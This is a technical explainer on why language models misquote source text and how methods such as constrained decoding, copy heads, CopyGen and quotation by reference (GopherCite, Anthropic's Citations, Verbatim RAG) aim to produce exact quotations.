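The models' scores became more human-like when Wang and colleagues made them condense the material into at most four labelled notes and then answer from the notes alone. The researchers measured the similarity between the models' and people's scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical distributions. On the digit task, the notes raised the similarity for Qwen3-8B by 0.61. If the maximum score was 20, perfect models would have a similarity of about 0.34 to people, so the notes brought this model close to 0.95.

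However, the models with notes didn't always lose the same information that people forget. The notes resemble the summaries that agents write when a conversation gets too long. In both cases, the wording disappears because software removes the original text, not because the model forgets it.

One of the ten tasks, the closest to quotation, was to repeat a short story as precisely as possible. But Wang and colleagues scored the responses by similarity in meaning, so a good paraphrase could do well. The result therefore doesn't show how accurately people or models reproduced the wording.

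### Do errors that keep the meaning come from the meaning?

Many misquotations keep the meaning, as when Perplexity changed "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". This fits the third premise but is weak evidence for it, because a model that chose words only because they usually go together would often produce synonyms too. Words that fit the same sentence tend to have similar meanings.

Other errors can't come from keeping the meaning and losing the wording. Zhang and colleagues found that small models often miscopy random keys, and leading models failed on strings of two symbols in tests by Wen and colleagues. Neither the keys nor the strings have any meaning to keep. And an agent that has only a summary of a page doesn't have the wording to lose. The third premise is therefore true of some misquotations at best.

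### Quoting from training data

A model quoting from its weights is more like a person quoting from memory. It has no text to consult, and repetition makes exact wording easier to reproduce. It may also retain what a passage is about but not its words.

*GhazalBench* (Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested this with couplets by Hafez and Saadi, two classical Persian poets whom Iranians often quote in conversation. Each model got the poet's name and the first verse of a couplet, then had to write the second verse or choose it from three options. A written verse counted as correct even if up to a fifth of its characters were wrong.

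GPT-5.2 correctly completed 44.5 percent of 438 couplets by Hafez but only 2.6 percent of 498 by Saadi. Most models did much better when they could choose from a list of options. Their errors in writing out the verse included paraphrases and verses from other poems.

Like the models, people recognise wording more easily than they produce it. But this gap doesn't require separate memory traces for wording and meaning. A model must get every token right to write a verse exactly, whereas it only needs to assign the verse a higher probability than the two alternatives to choose it.

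Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh also tested whether knowing the meaning helps. When they gave GPT-5.2 a prose explanation of the couplet, its score on Hafez rose from 44.5 to 51.6 percent. When they paraphrased the explanation in mostly different words, the score returned to 44.5 percent. The benefit seems to have come from particular words rather than the meaning. If so, GPT-5.2 lacked the wording and not the meaning, as the human comparison would predict. But giving it two actual words from the missing verse substantially lowered its score, which is hard to explain on any account.

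The way models reproduce memorised text also has a human parallel. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that some tokens in a memorised passage depended on the sentence's structure, as a closing bracket depends on an opening one, rather than on the words that prompted the passage. A model may therefore store only part of the wording and fill the gaps as it writes. Potter and Lombardi similarly proposed that people rebuild a sentence from its meaning and recently used words.

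Models and people fail to recall exact wording for different reasons. A model may never have learned the wording, or later training may have made it harder to retrieve. Its weights don't change while it is in use, so it doesn't gradually forget a passage between conversations.

### What would each explanation predict?

At least three other explanations compete with the idea that meaning takes over from wording. The model's expectations about usual phrases may outweigh the source, the model may lose its place, or it may never have received the wording. The explanations make different predictions:

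| Explanation | Rare wording | Longer passages | A phrase that recurs with different endings | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning takes over | Changes, but keeps its meaning | More errors per word if the wording becomes harder to retrieve | No special effect | Frequent, including unusual ones |
| Expectation outweighs the source | Becomes the usual phrase, even if the meaning changes | More errors in total, but not per word | No special effect | Only those more usual than the source's word |
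| The model loses its place | Little effect, and may help the model keep its place | More errors per word | Switches to the wrong ending | No special effect |
| The wording is missing | Almost always lost | Almost never exact | No special effect | Frequent until the model receives the source |

Wen and colleagues' tests with repetitive strings support the third explanation, at least for artificial text. The Memo Trap test supports the second, because GPT-4 usually chose a saying's familiar ending instead of the one the prompt specified. A preference for meaning over wording would not produce that error.

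Synonyms are the most common evidence in published misquotations and the least informative about the cause. An editor who finds "angry" where the source has "upset" can't tell whether the model paraphrased the source, chose the more common word, or worked from a summary.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would use sentences in which each explanation predicts a different wrong word. Suppose a new passage, which no model has seen in training, says of a plan: "The council gave it a chilly welcome." A few lines later, it says: "The press gave it a noisy welcome." The model has to quote the first sentence, and researchers record the probability of each candidate after "The council gave it a":

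| Candidate | What an error would suggest |
|---|---|
| chilly | None (the source's word) |
| frosty | Meaning took over |
| warm | Expectation outweighed the source |
| noisy | The model lost its place |

"Frosty" means much the same as "chilly" and should be no more common before "welcome". "Warm" is the usual word there but reverses the meaning. The researchers would check these assumptions for each model by measuring each word's probability without the passage in the context.

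Those measurements would also show how the passage affects each candidate:

effect(w) = P(w | passage present) / P(w | passage absent)

In an invented example, adding the passage raises the probability of "frosty" from 0.5 to 3 percent and lowers that of "warm" from 60 to 4 percent. The sixfold rise for "frosty" means that the passage's meaning does influence the choice of words, but "warm" is still the more likely error. Meaning can therefore affect a quotation without causing most of the misquotations.

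The researchers would need hundreds of such passages, because a single sentence could have other peculiarities. They could vary the length of the requested quotation and remove the second "gave it a" from half of the passages. In another condition, the model would see only a summary saying that the council disliked the plan. If errors were common with the summary but rare with the full passage, the main problem would be that the model lacked the exact wording.

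Recording word probabilities would make the test useful even for models that rarely misquote, since a wrong word can become more likely without becoming the most likely. In a model with public weights, researchers could also remove the concept heads. If meaning causes the errors, this should lower the probability of "frosty" but not of "warm".

People could read the same passages and write down the sentence later. If they mostly wrote "frosty" while the models mostly wrote "warm", one theory would probably not explain both. The researchers could also vary the delay for people and the amount of intervening text for models, to see whether people and models make the same errors.

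### How deep is the resemblance?

The comparison with human memory could mean three things. It could be a useful description of altered quotations, which keep the gist of the source but not its wording. It could mean that people and models perform the same computation, so that the same conditions change their errors in the same way. Or it could mean that they share a mechanism, with similar internal processes producing the errors.

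Human memory research describes many of the models' misquotations well, but not their errors with random keys or their wrong attributions. Limited evidence suggests that people and models share a computation when models recall text from training. Repetition helps both, and both recognize text more easily than they produce it. The similarities are weaker when the text is in the model's context. Delay affects people much more than models, and most large models resist the word lists that produce false memories in people.

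None of these studies shows that models and people share a mechanism. Cao and colleagues warn that similar behaviour doesn't imply one, and psychologists haven't settled what the mechanism is even in people.

The difference affects how to prevent misquotation. A person who has forgotten the wording can look at the source again, and the same remedy works for a model that has only a summary. A model that misquotes text in its context needs a different remedy, because it already has the exact wording.

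## Can constrained decoding guarantee an exact quotation?

Constrained decoding can guarantee that the words in a quotation match the source, because software blocks any word that would depart from it. It can't guarantee that the model quotes the right passage or stops in the right place. If the software's copy of the source contains errors, the quotation can repeat them.

### How GopherCite quoted its sources

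*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes an early system of this kind. GopherCite, a version of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, answers a question and supports the answer with a quotation from a web page. It writes the answer, the page's title and the quotation as a single string, separated by unusual marks. For example, `%[` starts the quotation and `]%` ends it.

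The software tracks these marks with a finite-state machine, a program that switches between a fixed set of states when it reads certain input. The model can use any token while it writes its answer. For the title, it has to reproduce that of a document in its context. In the quotation, it can only use tokens that continue an unbroken run of text from the documents, or the mark that ends the quotation.

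Software blocks, or "masks", a token by setting its logit to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. The model's logits still determine which of the remaining tokens comes next.

GopherCite needed constrained decoding to quote its sources reliably. Menick and colleagues found it difficult to get verbatim quotations, especially long ones, by putting examples in the prompt. After a short round of fine-tuning, the model quoted perfectly about 75 percent of the time without constrained decoding.

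The mask was also an unfinished prototype. Later in training, the researchers still had to penalise the model for quotations that didn't match the source. According to their appendix, the mask accepted text from any document in the context, so the model could have quoted one page under another page's title. This was unlikely to matter in use, because the context for each attempted answer held only one page.

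### What the mask guarantees

Let S be the source and q the quotation so far. The permitted tokens are

A(q) = { v : q followed by v occurs in S }, plus the closing mark

and the software rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1:

p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u), summed over every u in A(q)

An empty quotation trivially matches the source S, and each permitted token preserves the match. The finished quotation must therefore be an unbroken run of text from S. The model can't get stuck, because it can always close the quotation.

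Even an accurate model misquotes some long passages, but constrained decoding with a working mask lets no wrong words through, however poor the model's logits are. Koo, Liu and He (2024) found the same contrast in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, where they required answers in a set format. Without a mask, a small Gemma model followed the format 9 percent of the time and a larger one 65 percent, but both always followed it when a mask was applied.

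For quotations, the guarantee has several conditions:

- The software must have the source's exact text. If it has only a summary, the mask produces exact quotations of the summary.
- The mask must apply to everything the reader will see as a quotation. If the model can also write ordinary quotation marks in the unmasked part of its answer, it can put anything between them.
- The software must compare the whole quotation with the source, not only the last few words.
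- No later step, such as an AI editing tool, can reword the result.

### Why the last few words aren't enough

Suppose the source is "the cat sat on the mat because the dog sat on the chair", and each word is one token. The table compares a rule that checks whether the whole quotation occurs in the source with one that checks only its last three words.

| Quotation so far | Next words if the whole quotation must match | Next words if only the last three must match |
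|---|---|---|
| the | cat, mat, dog, chair | cat, mat, dog, chair |
| the cat | sat | sat |
| the cat sat | on | on |
| the cat sat on | the | the |
| the cat sat on the | mat | mat, chair |

The three-word rule permits the false quotation "the cat sat on the chair" because "on the chair" occurs in the source. A four-word rule would permit it too, since the source contains "sat on the chair", but a five-word rule would block it.

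A rule that checks only the last k words lets the model jump between passages wherever the same k − 1 words occur twice with different continuations. Contracts can repeat long phrases, so no fixed number of words is safe for every source. A model that copies by matching recent context can make the same jump even without such a rule. A mask that checks the whole quotation against the source prevents it.

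### Finding the permitted words quickly

A simple program could search the whole source at every step, but this gets slow with long sources and many users. It could instead list every possible quotation in advance. The cat sentence has 13 words and 91 runs of consecutive words, which is manageable, but a document of 10,000 words has about 50 million.

A suffix automaton is a finite-state machine that avoids the long list by using each state to represent all the places in the source where the quotation so far could end. After "sat on the", there are two such places, one followed by "mat" and the other by "chair". After "cat sat on the", there is only one. The software moves to a new state with each word and reads the permitted continuations from that state.

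Koo and colleagues note that a regular expression (a standard notation for text patterns) matching every substring of the source grows with the square of the source's length, while the automaton grows only in proportion to the length. Their system therefore has a SUBSTRING_OF command that builds the automaton directly.

Building the automaton quickly matters because each user may supply a different source. Koo and colleagues built automata for other constraints, such as dates and JSON, in a few milliseconds at most. Outlines, an earlier tool, took seconds or tens of seconds.

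For large collections, developers often use an FM-index. It is based on a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. In the cat sentence, the entries "the cat sat", "the chair", "the dog sat" and "the mat because" are next to each other. Once the model writes "the cat", only the first entry still matches. *Autoregressive Search Engines* (2022) explains that the index stores this information in compressed form, usually in less space than the text. The time to find the permitted tokens depends on the size of the model's vocabulary, not the collection, according to *From RAG to RICHES* (2024).

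An FM-index looks up a string from its last character backwards, as *MindRef* (2024) explains, but a model writes forwards. Developers can solve this mismatch by indexing the text in reverse.

These systems use the index to find documents, not to produce quotations for readers. In Jain, Baldini Soares and Kwiatkowski's *1-PAGER* (2023), the model writes key phrases that narrow down a collection. For example, after it writes "Ten Commandments", its next phrase must come from a document containing those words. The same technique could restrict a quotation to the document the model has named. *LegalSearchLM* (2025) used an FM-index to ensure that every phrase a model wrote while searching for legal cases occurred in one of the cases.

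### Tokens, escaped characters and faulty sources

A model can often split the same text into tokens in several ways. In an example from Koo and colleagues, "foo" can be a single token or "f" followed by "oo". Software that compares tokens can reject an exact quotation because the model split it differently from the source. This can easily happen at the first word, because many models use different tokens for a word after a space and the same word after a quotation mark.

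Koo and colleagues solve this with a transducer, a second machine that spells each token out in characters. They combine it with the automaton for the source, so the mask accepts any tokens that produce the right characters.

A character-based mask lets a quotation start or end inside a word. It would accept "I'm not up" as a quotation from "I'm not upset". LLGuidance, an open-source library for constrained decoding, therefore lets developers choose the unit. The unit can be a character, a word, or a chunk that the developer has marked out, and the model can quote any run of those units. If each chunk is a sentence, the model can quote only whole sentences. All three options accept an empty quotation, which the developer has to rule out separately.

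Formats such as JSON change how some characters are written. JSON puts a backslash before a quotation mark, for example, so a correct quotation may no longer match the source exactly. The developer can convert the source in the same way before building the mask. The mark that ends a quotation can also be ambiguous, because it may appear in the source itself. Menick and colleagues penalised GopherCite for any quotation that contained one of its special marks.

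If the source text has errors, the mask forces the model to copy them. Suppose the software that scanned a page misread "modern" as "modem". The model would have to write "modem" or end the quotation before it, though without the mask it might restore the right word. Likewise, a masked model couldn't leave out the stray document stamp in one of Zhang and colleagues' contract clauses.

### Exact words from the wrong place

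If asked where the cat sat, a model with masked output could still quote "the dog sat on the chair". It could also stop at "the cat sat on", because any part of a valid quotation is also valid. In *1-PAGER*, the mask ensured that every answer occurred in the document collection, but only 31.7 percent of the answers to a set of test questions were correct.

Zhang and colleagues tested two rule-based methods on their copying tasks. One was a mask modelled on PICARD, a 2021 program that blocks invalid database queries, and it permitted only continuations consistent with the source. The other, Longest-Copy, found the longest match between the model's output and the source and copied what came next. The table gives average exact-match percentages for the three small models, along with the results for the researchers' own method, CopyGen:

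| Task | No constraint | PICARD-style mask | Longest-Copy | CopyGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13.7 | 0 | 0 | 23.6 |
| Articles | 62.3 | 62.5 | 12.4 | 86.4 |
| Code | 76.9 | 89.4 | 92.9 | 82.7 |
| Random strings | 54.5 | 54.5 | 0 | 88.4 |
| Average | 51.9 | 51.6 | 26.3 | 70.3 |

The PICARD-style mask scored zero on contracts because the models had to put the clauses inside JSON, which is a formatting problem rather than a copying problem. Without the contracts, the mask would score about 69 percent and the unconstrained models about 65 percent, with almost all of that lead coming from the code task.

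The result for random strings is more surprising, because a strict mask should prevent a slip such as "Ipv" for "IPv", yet the average score didn't change. Either most of the failures were wrong endings, or this version of the mask allowed some slips.

Longest-Copy takes its text directly from the source, so it shouldn't change any words, but it got only 12 percent of the article passages right and none of the random strings. Zhang and colleagues say both methods averaged poorly because they can't determine where a passage should start and stop.

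### How masking can distort the choice of passage

Masking also changes which valid text the model is likely to write. At each step, the software removes the blocked tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest, without accounting for how likely the model is to continue validly after each remaining token.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits. A string that starts with 0 must be 00000, but one that starts with 1 can continue in any way, so there are 17 valid strings. If a model assigns every string the same probability, each valid one should appear about 6 percent of the time. With a mask, the model starts with 0 half the time and then has only one way to continue. It therefore writes 00000 50 percent of the time and each of the other valid strings about 3 percent of the time.

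The correct probability of a token v, given that the finished text will be valid, appears in *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026):

P(v | valid text) = p(v) × h(q followed by v) / h(q)

Here h is the probability that the finished text will be valid if the model continues without a mask. Calculating h exactly would require considering every possible continuation, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical.

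In a quotation, this distortion can lead to the wrong passage. Suppose a source says "the plan failed" in one place and "the plan was ambitious" in another, and the model is inclined to paraphrase the first as "the plan was a failure". After "the plan", it gives "was" a probability of 80 percent and "failed" 20 percent. After "was", it gives "a" 99 percent and "ambitious" 1 percent. (The numbers are invented, and the model never stops after "was".)

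| Quotation | Probability without a mask | With a mask | Correct probability among exact quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| the plan failed | 20% | 20% | 96% |
| the plan was ambitious | 0.8% | 80% | 4% |

The model has already written "was" when the mask blocks "a", so it has to continue with "ambitious". The resulting quotation is exact but about something else, and readers may find this error harder to recognise than a paraphrase.

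A developer can avoid the distortion by letting the model write without a mask, discarding any quotation that isn't exact, and trying again. This is called rejection sampling. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains that constrained decoding arose because rejection sampling is inefficient. But it is inefficient only when valid output is rare. A model that quotes exactly 75 percent of the time, as GopherCite did without its mask, needs an average of 1.3 attempts if the attempts are independent. The best recent models would rarely need a second.

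Other methods are meant to correct the masked probabilities. Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, estimates how likely each permitted token is to lead to valid text. *GrammarRL* instead trains the model with the mask on and rewards it for the quality of the complete output.

The distortion gets worse when a mask also blocks acceptable text. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, studied a mask for the programming language TypeScript that rejected some valid programs, including any that used a function before defining it. In one case, a model had written "is" and the mask blocked it from completing the name "isPalindrome", so it wrote "isNaN", an existing function that does something else. The program was valid but gave wrong answers. On one set of problems, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82 percent without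 the mask and 72 percent with it.

They also tested masks for TOML, a simple format for settings files. A mask that accepted all valid text improved results by 2.5 percent for a large model and by up to 54 percent for a small one. When the researchers made the mask reject some valid text, results fell by up to 97 percent compared with the mask that accepted all of it.

A substring mask is incomplete if it blocks quotations that a reader would accept. It may reject a straight apostrophe where the source has a curly one, a capital letter at the start, or a marked omission. The model may then switch to a different passage. Biagiola and colleagues didn't test quotations, so the size of this effect is unknown. Developers can reduce the risk by making the mask ignore harmless typographic differences. They can also train the model to write text that the mask accepts, which recovered part of the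 loss in TypeScript.

### How CopyGen decides when to stop

CopyGen adds three small trained components to a model without changing the model's own weights. Each makes one decision.

1. **When to copy.** The software finds the longest run of text at the end of the model's output that also occurs in the source. If it has at least five tokens, the first component decides whether to start copying.
2. **How far to copy.** The second component proposes a number of source tokens. For Qwen3-8B on scientific articles, the median proposal was 197 tokens.
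3. **When to stop.** The third component checks the proposed tokens in order, and CopyGen keeps them up to the first one that fails. In the same test, it kept a median of 140.

The check uses the margin between the source's token s and its strongest rival, plus a learned correction b:

adjusted margin = z(s) − max z(v) + b, where v is any token other than s

CopyGen adds a correction to each token's margin, and the token passes if the result is above zero. The correction can range from −8 to 8 and depends on the margin and on the model's internal state at that point. Suppose "upset" is the source's word and has a logit of 6, but "angry" has 7. The margin is −1, and a correction of 2 raises it to 1, so CopyGen copies "upset". At the end of the passage, the next source token might have a margin of 0.5, and a correction of −2 would lower it to −1.5 and stop the copying.

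This learned correction accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. Without it, Qwen3-8B's average fell from 77 to 60.5 percent, almost exactly its score without CopyGen. Adding 1 to every margin helped only slightly, because slips and correct stopping points can have similar margins, and a fixed correction moves both in the same direction.

CopyGen raised the average exact-match score of the three small models from 51.9 to 70.3 percent. Fine-tuning alone raised it to 91.3 percent, and combining the two raised it to 95.2 percent. Without fine-tuning, CopyGen also made the models about 15 times faster because they could accept many tokens in one step.

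Some of the improvement comes from learning the conventions of each task. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B's CopyGen components only on articles and code, the model's score on contracts stayed at 16 percent, compared with 35 percent when the training included contracts. On articles and code, most of the gain remained even without training on the task being tested.

CopyGen improves accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. It doesn't help with the first five tokens of a passage, and when it rejects a source token, the model can write any token in its vocabulary. Even with fine-tuning, about one answer in 20 was wrong. A developer could add a mask to prevent changed words, but where the quotation ends would still depend on the trained components.

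### Which tools offer this, and for which models?

Developers who run a model themselves can use substring constraints today. LLGuidance offers them by character, word or chunk, and llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer, supports LLGuidance's grammars. Another library, XGrammar, offers the character and chunk versions but not yet the word version, according to its *Lark Grammar* documentation. Both libraries can let a model write freely until a chosen mark appears and then enforce a grammar, which is how GopherCite's quotations worked.

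Developers once couldn't use constrained decoding with closed models. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that services such as OpenAI's didn't give developers the token probabilities that the method needs. Developers still can't mask tokens themselves on OpenAI's service, but they can now supply a grammar for OpenAI to enforce. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes custom tools, which receive free-form text from a model, and LangChain's *custom tool* documentation shows how to attach a grammar to one with GPT-5.

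The grammar applies to the text that the model sends to a tool, not to its reply, so the developer would have the model send its quotation to a tool and then display what the tool received. A grammar that lists every sentence of the source would limit the model to quoting whole sentences, but it would be unwieldy for a long document. LLGuidance's substring notation is more compact, but developers would need to test whether OpenAI also accepts it. They should also check the output, because a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Custom Lark tool outputs are not guaranteed to conform to the CFG*, raises doubts about whether GPT-5 always follows the grammar.

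These options require programming. Benj Edwards had no practical way to apply such a constraint to ChatGPT's reply.

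## Can a model copy or point to the source instead of rewriting it?

A copy mechanism lets a model select a word by its position in the source, which makes an exact quotation more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Quotation by reference guarantees the wording, because the model only picks a passage and ordinary software inserts the stored text. The model can still pick the wrong passage or write something false in the text around it.

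### From pointer networks to Copy-Paste Language Models

Oriol Vinyals and colleagues introduced pointer networks in 2015. A pointer network chooses a position in its input instead of a word from a fixed vocabulary. It can therefore reproduce a name that wasn't in its training data, but it can't produce a word that the input doesn't contain.

Researchers soon combined pointers with ordinary word prediction. CopyNet (2016) puts the scores for vocabulary words and source positions into a single softmax, so they compete. The pointer-generator network (2017), a system for summarising text, calculates a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, that divides the probability between copying and ordinary word prediction. These mechanisms mostly helped with rare words, and Zhang and colleagues note that the mechanisms weren't designed to copy text character for character. Interest faded once transformers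 became dominant, because attention already lets a transformer retrieve any earlier token.

Nathan Godey and Yoav Artzi of Cornell University revived the idea in October 2026. The models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* have the usual output component, which gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. They also have a copy head, which gives a probability to every earlier position in the context. A model of this kind predicts the next token as follows:

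1. The copy head compares the model's current state with each earlier position, much as attention does, and gives each position a share of the probability.
2. It adds up the shares of positions that hold the same token. If "upset" occurs at two positions with shares of 0.6 and 0.35, its copy probability is 0.95.
3. The ordinary output component gives some probability, c, to a special copy token that never appears in the text. This is the gate.
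4. The copy head can also put a share, s, on a "sink", which stands for no position at all. This hands control back to the ordinary output when nothing in the context fits.

The total weight on copying is

λ = c(1 − s)

and the probability of a token v is

p(v) = (1 − λ) × vocabulary probability of v + λ × copy probability of v

The model learns the gate while training to predict the next token of ordinary web text, without labels marking which tokens to copy.

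Godey and Artzi trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, with and without the copy head, on up to 200 billion tokens. They mainly compared perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options that would leave a model just as uncertain about the next token. On PDF documents unlike the training text, the copy head lowered the perplexity of the largest models by 0.5 to 1.5 points and added only 0.5 percent more weights.

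They also hid a seven-digit number in filler text of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens and asked the largest models to retrieve it:

| Tokens the model can attend to | Found without copy head | Found with copy head |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier tokens | 49.7% | 54.8% |
| All in some layers, the last 256 in others | 58.2% | 83.6% |
| The last 256 only | 14.3% | 99.4% |

The copy head isn't limited to the last 256 tokens, which explains the large gain in the bottom row. In another test, the models had to answer questions from documents that only the copy head could reach. They kept 90 to 97 percent of their normal accuracy when the two relevant paragraphs came with five irrelevant ones. With 500 irrelevant paragraphs, they answered 34 to 38 percent of the questions correctly.

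None of this measures quotation. The closest test gave models a string of random tokens followed by the same string again. Two of the three kinds of model with a copy head predicted the repeat almost perfectly at every length, while ordinary models got worse as the distance grew.

Much of the improvement in perplexity didn't come from copying itself. The models also got better at predicting tokens they didn't copy, and most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers stopped the copy head's training signal from reaching the rest of the model. In the smallest models, the older designs did nearly as well as the new copy head. Perplexity was 16.34 without copying, 15.94 with a pointer-generator gate, 15.88 with CopyNet's shared softmax and 15.85 with the new head.

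### Why a copy head can still misquote

The formula for p(v) mixes two sets of probabilities, and a mixture leaves some probability on wrong words. Suppose the weight on copying is 0.9, and the source's next word has a copy probability of 0.95 and a vocabulary probability of 0.2. Its total probability is

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.875

If the model samples 20 words, each with an 87.5 percent chance of being right, it gets all of them right about 7 percent of the time (0.875 to the power of 20).

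Even with the weight on copying set to 1, each word would have a 0.95 probability of being correct, so the model would get all 20 right about 36 percent of the time. The copy head selects a position separately for each word, so it can jump from one passage to another. It can also copy from the user's question or the model's own answer, since both are in the context.

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, instead gets all 20 words right, because a word with a probability of 0.875 is more likely than any alternative. In general, it is certain to pick the source's word whenever the weight on copying times that word's copy probability is more than a half.

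The source's word can still lose, though. Take Nabokov's "comments to his lines", and suppose that the weight on copying is only 0.3 at the word "to". The copy head gives "to" 0.95, while the ordinary output gives "on" 0.9 and "to" 0.05. The total for "to" is 0.32, but "on" gets at least 0.63, so the model misquotes the phrase every time. (These numbers are invented, like those for the 20 words.)

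Developers can also train an ordinary model to copy more from its context, as Long, Zhang and colleagues propose in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2026). They found that answers that copied more of the supplied text tended to contain fewer claims that conflicted with it or went beyond it. This training should also make exact wording more common, but the model still generates every word itself.

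### Copying for speed

Some software copies runs of text from the source, but only to save time. A model normally does one round of computation per token. *Inference with Reference* (Yang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called LLMA that takes a run of tokens from a source document as a draft. The model checks the whole draft in one round, and the software keeps the tokens before the first one that the model wouldn't have chosen. This can more than double the speed when the answer overlaps heavily with the source. *CopySpec* (Dumitru, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method that looks for a repeated sequence in the conversation and drafts the tokens that followed it earlier.

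LLMA's output is identical to what greedy decoding would produce, so it includes the same misquotations. Suppose a model quoting Shambaugh has written "I'm not" and would continue with "angry". The software drafts "upset and you can contact me" from his post. The model gives "angry" a higher probability than "upset", so the software discards the correct draft and the model writes "angry". Zhang and colleagues make this point about both LLMA and CopySpec. CopyGen's learned corrections, by contrast, can override the model's ranking of words.

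A wrong draft wastes time but doesn't cause an error, because the model rejects it. Such drafts are common enough that Eisenstadt, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, trained small detectors to determine from a model's internal state whether it is about to copy or has only repeated a few words by chance. Given one case of each kind, the detectors would score the real copying case higher more than 99 percent of the time. The researchers use this signal to choose the faster source of drafts. Quotation software might use it to decide when to switch from the model's wording to the source's, although the signal doesn't show where the passage should end.

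### How quotation by reference works

In quotation by reference, the model doesn't write the quoted words at all. Suppose a user supplies this invented news report and asks why the council rejected the plan:

- **S1:** The council rejected the plan on Tuesday.
- **S2:** Most members thought it too costly, though they praised its design.
- **S3:** They will vote again in May.

The request then goes through four steps:

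1. Software splits the report into sentences, stores them and adds the labels S1 to S3.
2. The model reads the labelled text and the question. It answers, "Members objected to the price", followed by the label S2.
3. Software checks that S2 exists. If the model had returned S7, the software would reject the label and could ask again.
4. Software looks up S2 and inserts the stored sentence in quotation marks.

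The reader sees the model's remark about the price, followed by "Most members thought it too costly, though they praised its design." If the lookup works properly, the quoted text matches the stored text exactly, however badly the model copies. Unlike masking, this method doesn't require access to the model's logits, so it also works with closed models.

Using a label also largely removes the problem of length, because a label doesn't get longer when the quotation does. At 99.9 percent accuracy per token, a 200-token quotation is exact only about 82 percent of the time, but a three-token label would be right 99.7 percent of the time. The comparison is rough, since choosing the right label may be harder than copying the next word.

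When the model does get a label wrong, the reader gets an accurate quotation of the wrong sentence. In a document with sentences labeled S1 to S300, most slips would produce another valid label and pass the check in step 3. Random codes would be safer. There are 46,656 possible codes of three letters or digits (ignoring capitals), and 300 sentences would use less than 1 percent of them, so a random slip would almost always produce a code that isn't assigned to any sentence. Random codes don't help if the model misjudges which sentence answers the question and copies that sentence's code correctly.

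### Deterministic quoting and Anthropic's Citations

Matt Yeung's *Deterministic Quoting* describes a 2024 system that gives every section of a document a unique reference, such as the title and code of an entry in a medical classification. The software prompts the model to quote whole sections with their references, then discards the model's wording, which might be wrong, and keeps only the references. If a reference exists, the software inserts the stored section on a blue background. If not, it treats the quotation as invalid.

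Yeung compared this with an ordinary question-answering system on 60 test cases. The blue boxes contained no invented text, as the design ensures. The share of relevant quotations was 92 percent, against 90 percent for the ordinary system, a difference of about one case. False statements outside the quotations fell from 12 to 2 percent, or from about seven cases to one. These results are encouraging, but the test was small and the data aren't public.

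Anthropic offers quotation by reference to developers using its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, and Claude can cite one sentence or several in a row. Developers can also supply their own units, such as list entries or parts of a transcript. Claude writes each citation in an internal format, and the software converts it into the quoted text and its location. The location is a range of characters for plain text, but only a range of pages for a PDF.

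One of Anthropic's examples uses the text "The grass is green. The sky is blue." Claude answers that the grass is green, and the software attaches the first sentence, at characters 0 to 20, in a separate field. A developer who wants exact wording must display the attached text, because Claude's answer can still be a paraphrase, and putting quotation marks around it would again risk misquoting the source.

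In May 2026, Anthropic's *Citations* described the results as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The November version omits that passage, which may be only an editorial change. A separate Anthropic guide rules out citations to documents or locations that the developer didn't supply.

Anthropic doesn't promise that every claim will have a citation. When Claude extracts several facts from a document, developers have to check that each fact has at least one citation. A prompt that asks only for JSON may produce few citations or none. Claude can't cite a scanned PDF that has no extractable text.

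In Anthropic's own tests, the feature gave more complete and precise citations than prompting did. It is also cheaper than having the model write out long quotations, because Anthropic doesn't charge for the quoted text as output. Thomson Reuters, which uses Claude in its legal assistant CoCounsel, first built its own citation system but found it hard to maintain. Willison thinks deterministic quoting is a great idea but complex to build. With Anthropic's version, developers still have to find the relevant documents themselves.

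### Exact words, wrong passage

Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), from the research company KR Labs and TU Wien, tested how well such a system chooses what to quote. Their system, described in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, answers questions about hospital patients from their medical notes. A model first marks the relevant sentences, then writes a template for the answer, which software fills with the marked sentences.

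Of the sentences this system cited, experts had marked 48 percent as essential. The system found 57 percent of all the essential sentences. A larger model without the template method was more selective, with 72 percent of its citations essential, but it found only 22 percent of the essential sentences.

KR Labs now offers the method as open-source software and, in *Verbatim RAG*, presents it as a way to prevent hallucination. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, applied it to more than 114,000 papers on computational linguistics. They tested how well various models could select the useful parts of a retrieved section, using 100 query-section pairs. The best was a small model, with 150 million weights, that can't reword a section because it only labels each token as relevant or not.

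About 65 percent of the words it selected were relevant, but it found only 45 percent of the relevant words. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 53.6 out of 100, compared with 48.7 for the best large language model. A score near 100 is unrealistic, because the task is partly subjective and the researchers annotated only 20 queries themselves. Still, "hallucination-free" in the paper's title is true only of the quoted words. For a query about the number of downsampled training examples in a study of hate speech, one search result gave the sizes of its datasets but never mentioned downsampling. Four of the tested models quoted from it anyway.

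A correct label doesn't identify the speaker either, as with the AI agent's words in Shambaugh's post.

An exact lookup can't correct errors in the stored copy either. When Recski and colleagues converted the papers from PDF, the software replaced figures and some formulas with placeholders. A quotation from such a page would match the stored text but not the paper. The same problem arises when an author edits a web page after the software has saved it.

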